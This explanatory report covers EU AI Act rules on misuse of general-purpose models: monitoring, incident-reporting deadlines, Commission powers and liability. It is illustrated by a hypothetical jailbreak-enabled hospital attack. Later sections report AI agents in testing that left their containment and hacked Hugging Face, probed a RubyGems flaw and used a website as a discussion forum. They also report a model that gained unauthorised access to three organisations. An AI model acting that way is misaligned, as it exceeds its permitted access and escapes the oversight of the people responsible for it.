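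An open-weight provider should assume that misusers will remove the refusals and retrain the model. It can publish the weights only if the risks would still be acceptable. If they are acceptable only with monitoring or vetting, it could instead offer the model on its own servers. A provider that relies on filtered training data has to show how much retraining it would take to undo the filtering and which of the misusers in its scenarios could do that much. On the evidence from 2026, filtering alone would rarely be enough against a skilled group.

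An open-weight provider must protect the weights under Commitment 6 until it publishes them. After that, it still has to check public sources for signs of misuse. Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model as a possible response to an unacceptable risk. An open-weight provider can take down its download page, but it can't recall the copies that other people have made.

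## How do regulators learn of misuse, and what can they do about it?

The AI Office can't see what people type into a model, so most of what it knows about misuse comes from providers. They have to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models itself and fine providers that break the rules.

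### What providers have to watch for

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor each model after release. This should show whether a risk they accepted has become unacceptable and whether they need to update the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods, which signatories must consider, though they don't have to use all of them. For misuse, the most useful are probably privacy-preserving analysis of requests and answers, anonymous reporting channels, and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses such as a new jailbreak.

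A provider that sells its own chatbot has to monitor the model in that chatbot too. The provider sees much less when people use the model through another company's product.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office can therefore learn about a weakness from outsiders, sometimes before criminals have used it.

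### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 sets deadlines, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
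| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even without proof. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

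Suppose the five criminals from the first Tern scenario lock the computers of a regional hospital on 1 March. The hospital turns away ambulances, and a patient dies on the longer journey to another hospital. Tern's filters miss the attack because the criminals split the work between several stolen accounts. On 9 March, police find records of the attack on a rented server and contact the company, which matches the records to its own logs the same day.

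The company now has until 19 March to report the death, but only until 14 March to report the cybersecurity breach. The hospital has restored its systems from backups but permanently lost two weeks of patient records. If that loss makes the disruption irreversible, the deadline is 11 March, so the company reports that day to be safe. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, the model's part in it, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities.

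The company must then update the report at least every four weeks, by 8 April and again by 6 May. The company finds that the criminals used a jailbreak from a public forum, fixes the weakness and considers the incident resolved on 20 May. The final report is due within 60 days, by 19 July. It must include a root cause analysis covering the criminals' requests, Tern's answers and the failure of the safeguards, along with any related patterns, such as other accounts that tried the same jailbreak.

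The deadlines might never have started if the police hadn't called, because they run from when the company finds out. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known sooner, but it also gives a company that monitors badly more time. Measure 9.1 reduces this problem by requiring signatories to review police and media reports and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents, though this helps only if somebody can tell which model the criminals used.

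### When has a model "led to" a crime?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" causes one of several harms. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of the terms in this definition are undefined or vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers serious incidents, but it is about high-risk AI systems, whose providers report under a different article.

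Misuse fits the definition awkwardly. Tern arguably didn't malfunction, because it did what the criminals asked. A provider could argue that the criminals caused the patient's death, since they chose the hospital and decided to lock its files, and that Tern was only a tool. But if a human decision always broke the chain of causation, "indirectly" would mean very little and hardly any misuse would be reportable. The Code also counts against this argument, because it includes cyberattacks among the incidents that signatories must report.

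It is harder to say how small a contribution still counts. These are four versions of the same attack:

- **Tern carries out the break-in itself.** This is clearly reportable.
- **Tern finds the flaw, and the criminals do the rest.** This should be reportable too, since the attack depended on the flaw.
- **Tern translates the ransom note.** The note played no part in locking the files or in the patient's death, so the link is weak.
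- **Tern taught one of the criminals about networks a year earlier.** Treating this as a cause would make almost any education reportable.

A sensible test for reporting is whether Tern made a real contribution to a step that the attack needed. Asking whether the attack would have failed without Tern would be a mistake, because criminals can often switch to another model, and in those cases no provider would have to report. Neither the Act nor the Code states such a test, so two providers could treat the same case differently.

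### What goes unreported?

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't. For example, the criminals might get into the hospital's network with Tern's help, but an alert technician disconnects them. A near miss is nearly as informative for assessing misuse as a successful attack, because it shows who tried, how far they got and which safeguards failed.

Under the Code, signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss may require them to update the Model Report or reassess their Framework. Serious incident reports must also mention near misses that seem connected to the incident. But a near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, so the AI Office may hear about it months later or not at all.

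*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm. Reporting every such event individually would be impractical, given that Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. The AI Office would learn more from regular totals by type of misuse and detailed reports on the few cases that came closest to serious harm.

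Small crimes can also go unreported even when they add up to a large loss. If Tern helps fraudsters take €200 from each of 100,000 people, the total is €20 million, but no single victim has clearly suffered "serious harm to property". The Code lets signatories combine similar serious incidents in one report, but doesn't specify whether many minor incidents together count as a serious one.

The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on the provider's judgement, although they involved AI agents that had no human instructions to attack, rather than people misusing AI. OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report on an incident in May at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed that incident in September and said the agents had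 tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. It also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as a discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but similar ones in future may not be. One possible gap is that the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms the Act lists, such as serious damage to property.

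Even a full report is the provider's own account. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation. This matters for misuse because the company that built the safeguards also explains why they failed.

### Whistleblowers, victims and the scientific panel

The AI Office has some sources of information that don't depend on a provider's willingness to report misuse. It has a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since November 2025, it has also had a tool for anonymous whistleblowers (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). An employee could use it to reveal that a company had switched off its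 filters or ignored warnings about a group misusing its model.

Victims report to different authorities than the company does. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a hospital must send its national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant attack, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. In the Tern example, national officials would therefore know about the attack a week before the company did. They might not know that the criminals had used AI, let alone which model, and the AI Office might hear nothing until the company reported.

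The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

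An alert could be especially useful when misuse involves several providers. If criminals used three companies' models together, each company might see only harmless-looking requests, but the panel could combine the evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf. No alert appears to be on public record so far.

### What the Commission can do

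*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers: requesting documents under Article 91, conducting evaluations under Article 92 and requesting corrective measures under Article 93. The Commission can also impose fines under Article 101. The examples on the right show how it might use these powers against misuse.

| Power | Main conditions | Example |
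|---|---|---|
| Request information | The Commission must state its purpose and legal basis | Ask how many accounts the provider banned for hacking, and how it found them |
| Evaluate the model, with outside experts if necessary | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | Try to get past the safeguards |
| Require safeguards | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | Limit the cyber functions to vetted customers |
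| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate | Take the model off the EU market until the provider fixes a weakness |
| Fine the provider | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Penalise it for hiding what it knew about misuse |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine companies for giving it false information or refusing access for an evaluation.

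Restricting a model in the EU may reduce misuse faster than a fine, which typically follows a long investigation. But a restriction also affects every legitimate user there, and criminals elsewhere can keep using the model to attack European targets. A safeguard that the provider applied worldwide would give more protection.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen,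 the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies.

The question about monitoring is the most relevant to misuse. If the Commission gets detailed answers, it can compare how providers look for criminals and notice any that barely look. The answers are not public.

In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

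The best-known enforcement cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

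On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. That was still its position on 6 December, according to The Next Web's summary of the report (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

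The agents in these cases had left environments that were supposed to contain them, and nobody outside the companies had asked them to attack anyone, so this was not misuse. The investigations could clarify how the Commission interprets the requirements on risk assessment, security and incident reporting, but they won't settle how much a provider must do about criminals among its users.

### Are models under test exempt?

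The two companies may have a defence that a provider in a misuse case would usually lack. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of the models that hacked Hugging Face, some of which it hadn't released, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

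People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 does refer to risks from a model's "development", and under recital 114 providers should evaluate models before release. The lawyers could answer that a provider must assess these risks only for a model it later releases. The Commission's case would be stronger if the tested model was a new version of one already on the market.

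The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned tests of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's escape onto the open internet doesn't fit that description well, although it certainly affects the real world.

Signatories to the Code have less room to rely on the exemption, at least under the commitments they made, because the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development before release. But the Code can't extend the law, so the Commission would still need to show a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

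For human misuse, the exemption matters mainly when someone steals an unreleased model or an employee abuses one. Most people who misuse models use ones already on the market, which the exemption doesn't cover.

### What would a misuse case have to prove?

A provider isn't guilty of its customer's crime under the AI Act. The Commission would have to prove that the provider broke its own duties, and that it did so intentionally or negligently. In the hospital case, this would mean showing that:

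- Tern was a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, and the duties already applied to it;
- the company failed to do something that Article 55 required, such as assess a foreseeable kind of attack or respond to evidence that its safeguards didn't work;
- the company knew about the failure or should have known.

The Commission wouldn't have to prove that the patient died because of Tern, since a provider can breach Article 55 before anyone gets hurt. The death would matter more when the Commission set the fine, which depends on the gravity and duration of the breach. But a successful attack doesn't prove a breach, because an attack can succeed even after a provider has carefully assessed the risk and reduced it to an acceptable level.

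Late reporting would be the easiest breach to prove, because the Commission could compare the date of an internal email about the attack with the date of the report. Proving that a company failed to act on what it knew would be harder but feasible. For example, if Tern's company had read about the jailbreak in February and left it working until the attack in March, the Commission could ask the company to explain why it hadn't acted.

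The Commission would find it hardest to prove that the company had underestimated the number or skill of its misusers. The Code sets no correct figure, and the company could point to the wide disagreement among experts. Martino Lena argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, but that providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. For misuse, if every provider had to state how many capable misusers it expected and what evidence would change its estimate, the Commission could judge whether the estimate was reasonable when the provider made it.

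In a November letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, civil society groups said they want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about themselves, including their test results. Without that ability, the Commission would rely on the accused company for much of its evidence.

Victims may be able to seek compensation separately under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in a product contributed to somebody's death or injury, a third party's actions don't reduce the maker's liability. If Tern was placed on the market after that date, the patient's family could therefore sue its provider even though criminals carried out the attack. They would have to show that Tern was defective and that the defect helped cause the death. Courts will have to decide whether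 a model is defective because criminals can jailbreak it.

### Which laws reach the misuser?

The AI Act has little to say about the five criminals, whom national prosecutors would charge under ordinary criminal law. EU directives set minimum standards for many of the relevant offences, and most member states are bound by them:

- **Cyberattacks.** Directive 2013/40 covers illegal access to computer systems and interference with them. The maximum sentence must be at least five years for an attack on a critical infrastructure system.
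- **Terrorism.** Directive 2017/541 covers making or acquiring CBRN weapons with a terrorist aim, as well as research into them, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack.
- **Payment fraud.** Directive 2019/713 covers stolen card details and similar offences.
- **Intimate images.** Directive 2024/1385 covers sharing fake sexual images of a person without consent. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

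The directive on cyberattacks also covers people who sell hacking tools, but only if the tool is designed or adapted primarily for cyberattacks and the seller intends people to use it that way. Selling a general-purpose model wouldn't normally meet either condition.

These laws apply whether or not the criminal used AI, but police have to find the criminal first. If the suspects live in a country that won't extradite them, the EU can use its sanctions for serious cyberattacks to freeze their assets and ban them from entering. That may have little effect on a gang that keeps its money outside the EU. A provider's records can help police identify suspects, so monitoring is useful for prosecution as well as for risk assessment. When the criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, the provider has no such records.
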